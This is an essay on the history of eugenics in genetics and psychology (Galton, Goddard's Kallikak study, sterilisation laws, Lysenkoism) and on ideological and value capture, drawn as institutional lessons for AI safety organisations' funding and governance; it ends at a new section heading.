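# How genetics and psychology reformed after eugenics, and what AI safety organisations can learn

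## Eugenics in genetics and psychology, and what AI safety organisations are

Eugenics is the programme of improving a human population's heredity by influencing who has children. Francis Galton, an English scientist, coined the word in 1883. In the first half of the twentieth century, many leading geneticists and psychologists promoted eugenics, and governments, most notoriously those of Germany and many American states, passed eugenic laws. Geneticists and psychologists later tried to rid their fields of eugenics by criticising its evidence, cutting off its funding and changing the rules of their societies, journals and research committees. How far they succeeded matters to organisations that study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), because funders, employers or a shared outlook could come to determine what those organisations study too.

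Galton defined eugenics in a footnote, which his protégé, the statistician Karl Pearson, reprinted in *Life of Francis Galton*. Galton built the word on the Greek *eugenes*, "good in stock", because he wanted a short name for "the science of improving stock". The science covered mating and any other influence that would give "the more suitable races or strains of blood" a better chance of prevailing over the less suitable. Galton had ranked the races well before this. *Examining Psychology's Contributions to the Belief in Racial Hierarchy* (Faye, Bazar and colleagues, 2021), a historical review for the American Psychological Association (APA), quotes an 1869 book in which he put the average intellect of Black people "some two grades below our own".

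Positive eugenics encourages births among people thought to have good heredity, for instance through tax relief for middle-class parents. Negative eugenics discourages or prevents births among people thought to have bad heredity, through marriage bans, confinement or sterilisation. According to *Eugenics and Modern Biology*, by the historian of biology Garland Allen (2011), most eugenicists believed that intelligence, criminality, alcoholism and even poverty were largely genetic. They also believed that "low-grade" people were having more children than "high-grade" people, and the fear that society would decline unless somebody controlled reproduction lay behind both kinds of eugenics. People still dispute whether voluntary private choices, such as a couple's decision after a genetic test, count as eugenics.

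### Societies, journals and laboratories

The Eugenics Education Society opened in London in 1907. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) describes it as primarily a propaganda organisation. By the start of the First World War it had more than a thousand members, including doctors, politicians, lawyers, teachers and clergy. Its small early successes were some tax rebates for parents and the Mental Deficiency Act of 1913, which let the authorities confine "feeble-minded" people indefinitely but not sterilise them.

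The eugenics society's propaganda rested on the science of heredity, so its leaders badly wanted geneticists to endorse it in public. The first two presidents of the Genetical Society, the British geneticists' professional body, were both members of the eugenics society. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister and an honorary member, was president from 1919 to 1930. His successor, Reginald Punnett, had ended an early genetics textbook with the remark that "Education is to man what manure is to the pea."

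William Bateson, who co-founded the Genetical Society, sympathised with eugenics but never joined the eugenicists. He told them in 1921 that the two groups would work best "without organic connexion", since an applied science tends to absorb the pure science it draws on. In 1927, the year after Bateson died, the eugenicists wrote to the Genetical Society's members asking for their support. Only four joined, including Edith Rebecca Saunders, the society's other founder, but the distance between the two bodies seems to have depended a good deal on Bateson's opinion.

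The American Eugenics Society followed in 1926. *Facing Our History*, the American Society of Human Genetics' report on its own past and its field's, says the eugenics society's membership peaked at 1,260 in the 1930s, and that most members came from prominent, wealthy families and had no scientific training. The eugenics society sent exhibitions around county fairs, where judges in "Fitter Family" contests compared families on looks, behaviour, intelligence and health.

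Research went on in two main laboratories. Pearson ran the Galton Laboratory at University College London and founded a journal, *Annals of Eugenics*. Charles Davenport, a biologist, set up the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, in 1910, with Harry Laughlin as its superintendent. Pearson worked with statistics and distrusted the new genetics that followed Gregor Mendel, in which discrete units, later called genes, pass traits from parent to child, while Davenport was a committed Mendelian. He sent fieldworkers to survey families and drew up pedigrees for "feeblemindedness", "criminality" and "alcoholism". Laughlin edited *Eugenical News*, which, unlike *Annals*, also carried articles on race, immigration and sterilisation. Allen remarks that a reader of either journal would never have learned how much criticism eugenicists' claims met elsewhere.

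The Record Office was privately funded, first by the Harriman railway family and later by the Carnegie Institution of Washington, which stopped paying at the end of 1939. *To the Rescue* (1915), a notice in the medical press, gives some idea of how respectable the office's work looked at the time. It announced that Mrs E. H. Harriman would devote her fortune to the eugenic cause, declared that "no humanitarian endeavor has ever equalled this work of love," and listed a supervising board chaired by Alexander Graham Bell, whose members included the Johns Hopkins pathologist William Welch.

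### Psychology and the "feebleminded"

Psychologists gave eugenics its main category, "feeblemindedness", and a way of putting people into it. The term was a loose label for mental ability that doctors or psychologists judged too low for an independent life. The highest grade was the "moron", an adult who might look and talk like anybody else but whose mental development had supposedly stopped between the levels of a normal seven-year-old and a normal twelve-year-old.

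The best-known study of such people came from Henry Goddard, who directed research at a training school for "feeble-minded" children in Vineland, New Jersey. He had also brought the French psychologist Alfred Binet's intelligence test to America. *The Kallikak Family* (Goddard, 1912) begins with a resident he called Deborah, who had arrived at the age of eight. At twenty-two she could cook, carve furniture, make her own dresses and play the cornet from sheet music, but she scored at the level of a nine-year-old on Binet's test. Goddard wrote that "Heredity" accounted for such a person.

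His evidence was a family tree. According to Goddard, a soldier in the Revolutionary War, "Martin Kallikak", had a son by a feebleminded girl he met in a tavern, and later married a respectable woman. Goddard's fieldworkers traced 480 descendants of the son and classed 143 as feebleminded and 46 as normal. They traced 496 descendants of the marriage and judged them all normal. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the other 291 of the son's descendants, three in five, were unknown or doubtful. Most of the earlier generations were dead, so the fieldworkers judged them by reputation. Goddard wrote that with experience a fieldworker became expert at "inferring the condition" of people she had never seen, by comparing how neighbours described them with how those neighbours described people she had met.

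The book also contains cases that count against its conclusion. Goddard treated feeblemindedness as a Mendelian recessive trait, which appears only in children who inherit it from both parents, so two feebleminded parents should have only feebleminded children. He noted one exception in the large family of one such couple, a daughter, but his own list includes a second daughter who never showed any sign of the condition. Better-off families had raised both girls. Two of their aunts, whom "good" families had taken in, also grew up normal. Other fostered children did badly in his account, so these cases do not prove that upbringing was the cause, but Goddard could not separate the effects of upbringing from those of heredity. When Deborah's two youngest half-siblings tested normal for their ages, he predicted that the defect would appear later.

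In the preface, Goddard admitted to "rather dogmatic statements" and to conclusions that "do not seem scientifically warranted from the data". He said the lay reader needed them, and he asked scientists to wait for a larger book. He also thanked the philanthropists who had paid for the work.

Much later a genealogist identified the family as the Wolvertons. The special-education scholars Michael Wehmeyer and J. David Smith went through the family's records, interviewed descendants, and concluded that the Wolvertons had been poor rural people caught up in industrialisation, with no "bad blood". *Professor’s book refutes basis of classic psychology text* (University of Kansas, 2013) reports their findings. Deborah's real name was Emma Wolverton. She could read and write, and she worked as nanny to the superintendent's children. She died at 89, after 81 years in institutions.

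Four years later, Lewis Terman, who created the Stanford-Binet intelligence scale, repeated Goddard's Kallikak figures as plain fact, without Goddard's caveats. In *The Uses of Intelligence Tests*, Terman (1916) also wrote that physicians had recognised only the more severe cases of feeble-mindedness, whereas testing in schools showed about 2 per cent of pupils to be "real defectives". He expected tests to bring tens of thousands of them "under the surveillance and protection of society" and so to curtail "the reproduction of feeble-mindedness". The tests were supposed to measure the category more exactly, but they also made it much larger by adding people whose condition nobody had noticed before.

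Psychologists tested their largest population during the First World War, nearly two million men by its end. Robert Yerkes, the APA's president in 1917, led a committee on the psychological examination of recruits that included Goddard and Terman, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Psychologists Go to War*. The testers labelled 89 per cent of Black recruits "morons". Faye and colleagues attribute this result to culturally biased questions and procedures, and to an assumption that white Americans set the norm. Leaders of the profession were also involved in eugenics, and the same review cites a count of 31 APA presidents between 1892 and 1947 who held leading positions in eugenics organisations during or around their presidencies.

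### Laws and their victims

Indiana passed the first American law for involuntary sterilisation in 1907, and 30 states had one by 1931. State programmes sterilised about 70,000 people over the twentieth century. The American Society of Human Genetics attributes about 20,000 of these sterilisations to California and 7,600 to North Carolina. The practice spread partly because it cost less than long-term confinement. Eugenicists had first wanted to keep "defective" people in institutions until they were too old to have children, but an institution could sterilise people and then release them.

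Scientists' support helped sterilisation laws but did not guarantee that they passed. Goddard sat on a committee that in 1914 recommended segregation and sterilisation as the best ways to cut off "defective germ-plasm". According to *The Kallikak Family*, James Dennert's encyclopedia entry on Goddard's book, the director of a Virginia state hospital cited the Kallikak study in support of the state's sterilisation law. The US Supreme Court upheld that law in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927. British campaigners also sought a sterilisation law and courted geneticists, but Parliament defeated their bill in 1931.

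Congress restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe and from Asia in 1924, partly by tying national quotas to the 1890 census, taken before most southern and eastern Europeans had arrived. Laughlin had served the House immigration committee as its "expert eugenics agent" and had told its members that immigrants from non-English-speaking countries were biologically inferior. He gave the restriction a scientific justification, but hostility to immigrants was widespread anyway, and it is hard to say how many votes he changed.

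Laughlin also wrote a model sterilisation law, which several American states and Nazi Germany used as a blueprint. A German translation of *The Kallikak Family* had been in print since 1914, and supporters of the Nazi sterilisation law used the study. German eugenic policy later escalated to the murder of disabled people and to genocide.

### After 1945

The common belief that eugenics collapsed when the world learned of these crimes is partly right. Eugenics was already losing popularity in America in the late 1930s, and after the war most states cut back or ended eugenic sterilisation.

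North Carolina, by contrast, sterilised more people after the war than before. Its law let welfare officials propose people for sterilisation, and welfare departments that resented supporting Black families used this power against Black women. In the 1960s, Black women made up 60 per cent of the people the state sterilised involuntarily. Claude Nash Herndon advised the programme and performed sterilisations for it. He was also a president of the American Society of Human Genetics, which geneticists had founded in 1948 partly to restore their field's credibility.

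Scientists also continued to advocate eugenics. Drawing on archives and published work, Donohue argues in *The Bare Replacement* that post-war genetics strengthened eugenics, because its supporters now believed they had a proper science behind them. Theodosius Dobzhansky, a widely admired geneticist and a critic of racial theories, wrote in 1962 that segregation or sterilisation "is justified" for carriers of serious hereditary defects who are not competent to decide for themselves. At a London conference in the same period, Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, proposed licences for parenthood. "I do not see why people should have the right to have children," he said. Julian Huxley and Hermann Muller recommended artificial insemination with sperm from selected donors.

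Some geneticists objected to eugenic proposals. I. Michael Lerner pointed out in 1968 that everybody carries several harmful mutations, so a programme that stopped all carriers from breeding would end the species. But some of the advocacy went beyond conference remarks and received funding. In 1957 Curt Stern, then president of the American Society of Human Genetics, set up a fund at the request of the banker and eugenicist C. M. Goethe. It supported students who saw themselves as "carriers of desirable genes" and would try to father at least three children.

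Donohue adds that these geneticists seem to have written without knowing what state health officials were doing, and that the officials often gave no genetic reasons. If so, eugenics survived the war in two fairly separate forms, as an administrative routine and as a scientific ambition, and reforming one could easily leave the other unchanged.

### AI safety organisations

AI safety organisations are bodies whose stated purpose is to study or reduce serious harm from AI. Some are nonprofits, such as METR and Redwood Research in California, which depend heavily on foundations and wealthy donors. Others are teams inside the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies pay the researchers and also sell the systems they examine. University groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, combine academic salaries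 with outside grants. Governments also fund their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The comparison with eugenics concerns how institutions work: who pays for research, who may join, who can refuse a project, and what happens to a colleague who thinks the whole programme is mistaken. It does not imply shared guilt, since none of these bodies has done anything like what the sterilisation boards did. These questions remain even when people mean well. Goddard wrote that his donors believed they had found "an opportunity to benefit humanity".

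## What ideological capture and value capture mean

Ideological capture is a state in which a prior social or political commitment, more than evidence, decides what a field studies, accepts or rewards. People usually use the phrase as an accusation, and anybody can level it at a field whose conclusions they dislike. It is more useful if it rests on conditions that an outsider could check:

- The field's members, funders or rulers held the commitment before they had good evidence for it.
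- The commitment influences which questions researchers take up, how much evidence they demand, or who gets money, posts and honours.
- Contrary findings leave that influence intact, or researchers avoid the studies that might produce such findings.

A captured field meets all three conditions. Cancer researchers wanted to cure cancer long before they had data, and that goal shapes which research gets funded, but they drop a drug when trials show that it fails. American eugenics met all three conditions. Galton had ranked the races in 1869, decades before genetics was a science. Davenport's fieldworkers drew pedigrees for traits he already assumed were hereditary. Goddard explained away the normal test scores of Deborah's half-siblings.

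### Values in ordinary science

The condition about contrary findings does the most to distinguish capture from ordinary research, because values influence all research. Many philosophers once defended a "value-free ideal" for science. The philosopher Heather Douglas explains in *Values in Science* that this ideal allowed social and ethical values to influence which projects scientists took up and which methods they thought ethical, but not whether they judged that the evidence supported a conclusion. Few specialists still accept this ideal. *The new demarcation problem*, a paper on how to tell legitimate influences from illegitimate ones, reports a general consensus that values necessarily play a role in core areas of inquiry.

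Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide how much is enough, and that depends partly on how harmful a mistake would be. Doctors facing a deadly disease with no treatment can reasonably accept a new drug on weaker evidence than they would need if a good treatment already existed. Douglas calls this an indirect role for values, because they help to settle how much evidence is enough without adding to the evidence. In a direct role, a value is itself the reason for a choice. She accepts a direct role when a scientist picks a project out of interest, or rejects an experiment because it would make primates suffer. She rules it out when scientists weigh evidence, where it would amount to wishful thinking.

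The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2004) proposes a related test in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*. Values guide research illegitimately when they "drive inquiry to a predetermined conclusion". On this view the fault is dogmatism, and people can hold strong values without being dogmatic.

Anderson's example is a study of divorce by a team of feminist psychologists led by Abigail Stewart. Researchers who favoured the traditional family tended to ask what harm divorce did. Stewart's team saw divorce as both a loss and an opportunity for personal growth, so they followed families over time and asked people how they felt about the changes. Seventy per cent of the women judged that their personalities had improved. The team's values led them to look for growth but could not guarantee that they would find it. Anderson contrasts them with Judith Wallerstein, a clinical psychologist who argued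 that divorce scars children for life. Wallerstein drew her cases from a clinic, where people who had coped well would seldom appear. Anderson objects to this sample, but not to Wallerstein having values.

Some philosophers have objected that Douglas's distinction is little use for policing research, because nobody can read a scientist's mind. She answers that others can watch how a scientist argues over time. When new evidence reduces the uncertainty, the scientist's claims should shift. A scientist whose claims never shift is either putting values in place of evidence or fears one kind of mistake so much that hardly any evidence would be enough. Douglas thinks either is grounds for others to discount that scientist's views. A whole field can be checked in the same way, by looking at what it did after results went against its central claims.

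A field can respond properly to all its findings and still mislead people because of the studies it never ran. Douglas cites the philosopher Hugh Lacey, who compared the intensive research on genetically modified crops for mass markets with the much smaller effort on locally based ecological farming. Each crop study may be sound, but anyone who asks how best to feed a region will find far more evidence about genetically modified crops than about ecological farming. The definition above therefore also covers fields that avoid awkward studies.

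Helen Longino argues in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* that social values can enter science through background assumptions, the beliefs that connect data to a hypothesis and that researchers seldom state. For example, a correlation between a hormone and a behaviour is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if one assumes that hormones regulate the processes in which they occur. Longino argues that no mechanical procedure will remove these values, but criticism can at least expose them. For that, a community needs places to voice criticism, a readiness to change in response, public standards that critics can appeal to, and a "tempered equality" of intellectual authority.

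### Error, conflict of interest and regulatory capture

A field can be wrong without being captured. Early eugenicists hoped to eliminate "feeblemindedness" by stopping the feebleminded from having children. Then the geneticist Edward East realised that most harmful genes are hidden in healthy carriers, whom sterilisation and confinement would not reach. Robert Resta and Diane Paul write in *The American Society of Human Genetics Struggles to Face Its Past* that after about 1920 few if any eugenicists still expected to eliminate a trait. The eugenicists had made an honest mistake about how quickly their programme would work, and they corrected it but still thought the programme worthwhile.

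A conflict of interest exists when private gain, such as a consulting fee, could sway professional judgement. The usual remedy is disclosure, but an ideologically captured field may have nothing to disclose, because people who sincerely believe an idea will promote it without being paid. Regulatory capture occurs when a public agency comes to serve the industry it should be overseeing. The agency's officials may understand the facts and still act against the public interest, whereas ideological capture distorts what people believe the facts to be.

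### Value capture

Value capture concerns an agent's aims and does not require a doctrine. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen defines it in three steps in *Value Capture* (2024). An agent has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. The agent enters a setting, often an institution, that presents some value in an explicit form, typically simplified, standardised or quantified. That explicit version, unmodified, then comes to dominate the agent's reasoning in that area. Nguyen's opening example is a couple on holiday who refused to go to the opera because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbit counts.

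Nguyen's main example comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News and World Report* ranked the schools, they pursued different missions, and applicants had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most applicants wanted the "best" school on the list. Schools that kept to a mission the ranking formula ignored, such as serving a poor local community, fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants. Most of them gave up the mission. In Nguyen's view, the administrators may have kept their own values and yielded to bad incentives, but most of the students had come to care about the ranking itself.

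A person can use a number without undergoing value capture. Someone who counts steps to get fit, and stops counting if she feels no better after a few months, still judges the count by her own goal. Nguyen calls a less obvious case application capture. An academic still sincerely says that she cares about truth and understanding, but she judges her papers by their citations and plans the next one accordingly. Asking about her values would not reveal the capture, so one would have to look at her decisions.

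Institutions have good reasons to prefer crude measures. Nguyen takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. English land was once measured in hides, a hide being enough land to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, so only local people could say how big it was. A distant office can administer acres but not hides, although hides better reflect what the land is worth to a family. Nguyen argues that people and small groups do better with values they have adjusted to their own circumstances, and that a measure designed to work everywhere is hard to adjust in this way. He thinks a shared, rigid target may still be worth having for some things, such as vaccination rates or carbon emissions.

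Nguyen intends the definition to cover groups as well as individuals. People whose values fit them badly become bored or miserable, which can alert them to the problem. But an organisation has no such feelings, so it learns that a target has stopped serving its purpose only if somebody inside notices and has enough standing to be heard.

Capture is also harder to distinguish from mere incentives in an organisation, because every member may privately regret a target that they all pursue. What the organisation does when no reward is at stake is a better guide than its members' private opinions. The United Nations publishes a Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, and the committee behind it warned loudly that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. No concrete reward depended on the score, yet governments became very keen to raise theirs. Suppose an AI safety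 nonprofit counts its published evaluations because a funder wants the figure. It is in a similar position to the law school administrators. If it still chose its projects by that count after the funder had lost interest, it would be more like those governments.

Large organisations also need simple targets. Nguyen describes, in lightly fictionalised form, a campaign to defend the humanities at his university. The staff agreed to press for 5 per cent more posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen also wanted more creative work and a wider range of intellectual interests, but a changing set of representatives could not have tracked those for years. Nobody outside the group imposed the targets. Nguyen calls this value swamping, and he thinks some loss of this kind comes with acting together on a large scale.

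Ideological capture and value capture can occur separately. A department may chase citations without having an ideology, and a sect may hold an elaborate doctrine but measure nothing. In American eugenics they reinforced each other. Goddard classified Deborah by her test score regardless of what she could do, and the score made his doctrine about heredity look precise.

### Capture by selection

A field's views can change greatly even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose a funder starts with 1,000 grants for each of two research agendas, and in every round renews 80 per cent of the first agenda's grants and 60 per cent of the second's.

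| Rounds completed | First agenda | Second agenda | First agenda's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 800 | 600 | 57% |
| 2 | 640 | 360 | 64% |
| 3 | 512 | 216 | 70% |
| 4 | 410 | 130 | 76% |
| 5 | 328 | 78 | 81% |

After *n* rounds the first agenda's share is 1/(1 + 0.75ⁿ), where 0.75 is the ratio of the two renewal rates. No researcher has changed an opinion or skewed a result. The researchers still funded could truthfully say that the funder never told them what to think, and a search for conflicts of interest would find none.

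The outcome also depends on how the funder reallocates the money it frees each time. If it awards new grants in proportion to each agenda's surviving grants, the shares are those in the table. If it divides the new grants equally between the agendas, the first agenda's share rises more slowly and levels off at two thirds.

These figures do not prove capture, since the first agenda may have produced better work. Douglas reports that the philosopher Miriam Solomon thinks effort should be spread in proportion to the empirical success of different theories, and should not cluster for purely social or political reasons. The gap in renewal rates would meet her standard if it reflected differences in results. To check this, somebody would have to read the rejected applications alongside the accepted ones.

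*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a disagreement among cardiologists in the late 1970s about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown at Harvard thought that the vast majority of patients with irregular heartbeats needed no treatment, and his group tested drugs by whether patients lived or died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle tested whether the drugs made the heartbeat regular, which took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less. Drug companies preferred to work with researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began stricter tests, the companies cancelled his contracts.

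Morganroth's views did not change when the industry money arrived. The money let researchers like him publish a great deal, which led to them writing textbooks, organising symposia and sitting on the US drug regulator's advisory panels. Their measure became the default even among researchers who took no industry money. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. Estimates of the deaths the drugs had caused range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands.

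To rule out unconscious influence, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers who updated their beliefs only on their own and their colleagues' results, so money could not affect those beliefs directly. Newcomers learned their methods from existing members, most often from the productive ones, and industry money made its recipients more productive. Even modest funding made the community much less likely to settle on the better treatment. The effect vanished if all the researchers started with the same methods, because industry then had no differences in method to select among. An independent funder that rewards productivity alone can make things worse, because it gives more money to researchers whose productivity industry funding has already raised.

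The drug companies wanted profit, so this was not ideological capture. But the mechanism does not depend on the funder's motive. A foundation that sincerely believed in a social doctrine could produce the same effect without interfering with anyone.

### Muller as critic and eugenicist

The definition is easy to apply to Goddard but harder to apply to Hermann Muller, president of the American Society of Human Genetics in 1948. The society's report on its own history presents Muller as a critic of eugenics and quotes his 1932 attack on the "naïve doctrine" that the economically dominant classes and races are genetically superior. Resta and Paul call this account badly distorted, because in the same critique Muller wrote that the sterilisation of "imbeciles" was "of course unquestionable".

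In *Out of the Night*, written in 1925 and published ten years later, Muller proposed a scheme of his own, to inseminate large numbers of women with sperm from men of superior intellect and character. He believed that nobody could separate the effects of heredity from those of upbringing in a society divided into classes, so he moved to the Soviet Union. He tried to interest Stalin in the plan, failed and had to flee. In his 1949 presidential address to the human geneticists, he warned that harmful mutations were accumulating and would ultimately destroy humanity as we know it. He wanted the 3 per cent of people most burdened with such mutations to choose not to have children. In the 1960s he revived the insemination scheme under the name "germinal choice".

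J. B. S. Haldane, who later became president of Britain's Genetical Society, similarly both criticised and supported eugenics. According to Aylward and colleagues, he wrote in 1924 that many members of the Eugenics Education Society opposed measures to help poor children at the expense of the rich, which he thought a curious way to fight the evils of inequality. Yet he took the value of a socially responsible eugenics for granted from the 1920s until after the Second World War.

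Muller was not obviously dogmatic. He changed his methods, and he rejected rankings of class and race that many eugenicists accepted. He wanted to direct human evolution all his life, but people may keep a lifelong aim and still be open to argument about it. The evidence of capture is clearer for his colleagues. Resta and Paul think that few if any scientists in 1932 would have disputed his remark about sterilisation. If so, the critics and supporters of eugenics shared an assumption that their quarrels never tested. Longino warns that assumptions shared by a whole community escape its criticism, and can even gain strength by seeming to survive it. A field may therefore be captured even if its members often disagree.

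### Lysenkoism

Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, rejected chromosome-based genetics and taught that plants pass on traits they acquire from their environment. *Ideological Mandates in Publishing* (Urs, 2022), an essay by a doctoral student in cognitive science, explains that this appealed to Soviet leaders because, if the environment determines everything, the right conditions can erase any inborn advantage. Lysenko called his opponents "bourgeois" scientists. As director of the Institute of Genetics, he had great power over what others could publish.

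Eugenics made genetics easier to attack, because Lysenko's supporters could link the whole science to Nazi racial doctrine. Nikolai Vavilov, the leading Soviet plant geneticist, died in prison in 1943. In the summer of 1948 the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences held a session on biology, where a few geneticists defended their subject. On the last day Lysenko revealed that the Communist Party's Central Committee had already approved his report. Some of the geneticists recanted at once. Universities and institutes dismissed many others and stopped teaching genetics.

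Physicists helped bring back Soviet genetics. The state needed them for nuclear weapons, so they could speak with a freedom that biologists had lost. It also needed to know how radiation affects heredity. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, gave geneticists a place at his institute in the late 1950s. In June 1964 the physicist Andrei Sakharov spoke at the Academy of Sciences against electing one of Lysenko's allies, and the members rejected the candidate. Lysenko lost his political protection when Nikita Khrushchev fell from power that October, and he lost his directorship the next year. Geneticists began to rebuild their departments after a gap of more than fifteen years.

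Lysenkoism meets every condition for ideological capture, though the Soviet authorities said they were ridding biology of ideology. Their accusation was partly true, since some geneticists held eugenic views and Muller had tried to interest Stalin in his. But those views had no bearing on whether chromosomes carry heredity. Evidence that scientists have a political motive is a reason to check their work, but the Soviet authorities used it to justify rejecting genetics without checking.

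Urs also blames Lysenko's policies for famines that killed millions. This overstates Lysenko's part in the worst Soviet famine, in 1932–33, because he had little power then and the famine followed forced collectivisation and grain seizures.

### Two charges against science today

Urs brings up Lysenko as a warning about the present. She is one of a group of critics who say that commitments to social justice have captured parts of genetics and psychology. Her main example is the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*, whose guidance lets editors refuse or retract work that may harm groups of people. The critics' best argument is that rejecting sound work for its likely social effects biases the literature towards welcome findings. Readers assume that a result is missing because nobody found it, and they cannot measure the bias because they never see the rejected papers. Urs also objects to the journal's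 proposal to consult advocacy groups. She repeats another writer's question about how it would look if editors consulted anti-abortion campaigners before publishing a study of abortion and well-being.

Defenders of such rules can reply that scientists have long accepted ethical limits on research, and that Douglas herself allows values a direct role in decisions about what to do with finished work. A written rule also does not show how often editors apply it. The comparison with Lysenko is weak too, as Urs partly concedes, since nobody goes to prison and authors can try another journal. This defence works better when an editor asks for more careful wording, which leaves the evidence as it was, than when an editor retracts a sound finding. Such a retraction changes what readers take the evidence to be, which is much closer to capture.

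The opposite charge is that hereditarian commitments survive in both fields. Hereditarians hold that differences in traits such as intelligence, between persons or between groups, are largely genetic. Their critics' best argument is that a commitment can persist in a measure or a habit after everybody has renounced the doctrine. Resta and Paul give an example from genetic counselling, which advises people about inherited conditions. Until the 1980s, most studies of whether counselling worked measured its effect on the incidence of disability or on clients' decisions about having children. Researchers would have judged even a counsellor who completely rejected eugenics by a standard that eugenicists would have recognised. Aylward and colleagues point to a continuing tradition of playing down the early Mendelians' part in eugenics. They wrote their history at the invitation of the Genetics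 Society and its journal, *Heredity*, after critics denounced a 2021 article there as a defence of the statistician Ronald Fisher's eugenic work. They urge genetics organisations to combat a "contemporary revival" of eugenics.

Hereditarians answer that their view is an empirical finding. Studies of twins and adopted children indicate that genes account for a substantial part of the variation in test scores within the populations studied. A field that rejected this evidence for political reasons would itself fit the definition of capture. This reply is fair for differences between individuals, but it does not extend to differences between groups. If a farmer sows half a bag of mixed seed in rich soil and half in poor soil, genes will explain much of the variation within each plot, while the soil explains the difference between the plots. Anyone who infers a genetic difference between groups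 from heritability within them goes beyond the evidence, and one likely reason is a prior commitment.

Both charges could be true, either of different journals and departments or of the same department at different times. To test either charge, researchers can compare how referees, editors and funders treat studies of similar quality that reach opposite conclusions. If people will run that comparison only on their opponents, that is some evidence of their own bias.

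### Who may declare a field captured

Insiders know the work but share the field's assumptions, so Longino wants criticism from outside a community as well as from within it. Outsiders have assumptions too, and some outsiders benefit if the field is weakened. A rival discipline may want its funding, and a government may want less outspoken advice from a body it pays for, such as a national AI institute.

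Outsiders can also be right for years without having any effect. Scholars had documented the eugenic past of the American Society of Human Genetics for more than thirty years before the society acknowledged it, and Resta and Paul complain that the society's report never explains the delay. The Soviet Central Committee, by contrast, was wrong but could enforce its view immediately. It therefore seems reasonable to let anybody make the accusation but strictly limit who may act on it and how. Britain's Genetics Society was cautious when it asked historians of science and a practising geneticist for an account and left them to reach their own conclusions.

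Longino's conditions for effective criticism suggest some ways to keep a reform from becoming a purge. Accusers should name a particular claim or practice, so that evidence could clear it. The accused should be able to answer in the same journals and meetings, and keep their jobs while they do. The reformers' assumptions should face the same scrutiny. The 1948 session failed on all these points, because the party had settled the result before the geneticists spoke.

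Longino also argues that critics who show that an assumption lacks firm support can demand only that its holders admit it is open to question and hold it with less confidence. The holders need not abandon it unless it conflicts with agreed data or with the field's own values and aims, because the critics have not shown that it is false.

Even a fair reform can go wrong later through the selection of researchers. The people who exposed the old doctrine often end up on the committees that award grants and posts, where they may, in good faith, be slightly more likely to renew support for researchers who agree with them. The table above also applies to the reformers. One precaution is to reserve some money from the start for competent researchers who think the reformers are mistaken, and to have someone other than the reformers choose who receives it.

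## Whether better science ended eugenics

One account of how genetics gave up eugenics involves no reformers, only better science. The historian Kenneth Ludmerer put it forward in 1969, and Aylward and colleagues call it a "comforting narrative". The argument has three steps:

1. Eugenics rested on false genetics, above all on the belief that a single gene causes "feeblemindedness".
2. Geneticists found the errors.
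3. The field therefore corrected itself, and eugenics lost its scientific support.

If better science ended eugenics, open criticism can free a field from ideological capture, and new rules for funders, societies and journals add little. Critics did find errors in the science behind eugenics, some as early as 1913. But it is much less clear that eugenics depended on those errors or that exposing them ended it.

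### Heron and Pearson against Davenport

The first sustained attack on American eugenic research came from other eugenicists. In 1913 and 1914, Karl Pearson and his collaborators David Heron and Gustav Jaederholm published three pamphlets against Davenport's and Goddard's work on mental defect. Allen describes all three as strong eugenicists who feared that careless research would discredit their cause. Heron complained that the American work threatened to put eugenics "entirely outside the pale of true science".

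*Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*, the Legacies of Eugenics project's summary of the first pamphlet, lists his main objections. The Eugenics Record Office had told its fieldworkers to "make a special search" for the relatives that Mendelian theory required. Its published tables contradicted themselves, with people recorded as having "died early" in one place and as having married and produced twelve children in another. Like Goddard's family tree, the tables also included exceptions to the rule that two defective parents have only defective children. There were exceptions in 10 of 112 cases in one set of results and 15 of 22 in another, and Davenport explained them away.

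Heron also objected to Davenport's advice, "Weakness should marry strength". Under Davenport's own theory, the children of such a marriage would look normal but carry the gene, so following the advice would hide the defect for generations.

The second pamphlet disputed the idea that mental defect was a "unit character", a trait that one gene switches on or off. The project's *Pearson and Jaederhølm (1914) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect* explains that the two men used mental tests to argue against any sharp division between defective and normal people.

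These criticisms were largely correct but had little effect. Spencer and Paul (1998), in *The failure of a scientific critique*, point out that Heron and Pearson identified most of the lapses for which Davenport and Goddard are now notorious. Spencer and Paul conclude that a scientific critique needs certain social conditions to succeed. Pearson's group probably lacked them because it had spent years resisting Mendelian genetics itself. The Mendelians were winning that larger dispute, which gave them an easy reason to dismiss whatever came from Pearson's laboratory.

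Some eugenicists accepted the scientific point but thought it hardly mattered. In *Feeble-mindedness*, a review of Goddard's work, the editor of the *Journal of Heredity* granted that visible traits are complex but called this "a question of secondary importance" beside the danger that feeblemindedness would lower the intelligence of the whole race.

Pearson did not always meet the standard he set for the Americans. *Karl Pearson and eugenics* (2013) uses his later study of Jewish schoolchildren in Britain to show how a gifted statistician can reach misleading results when he ignores his own possible bias.

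### Morgan, Jennings and the critics of the intelligence tests

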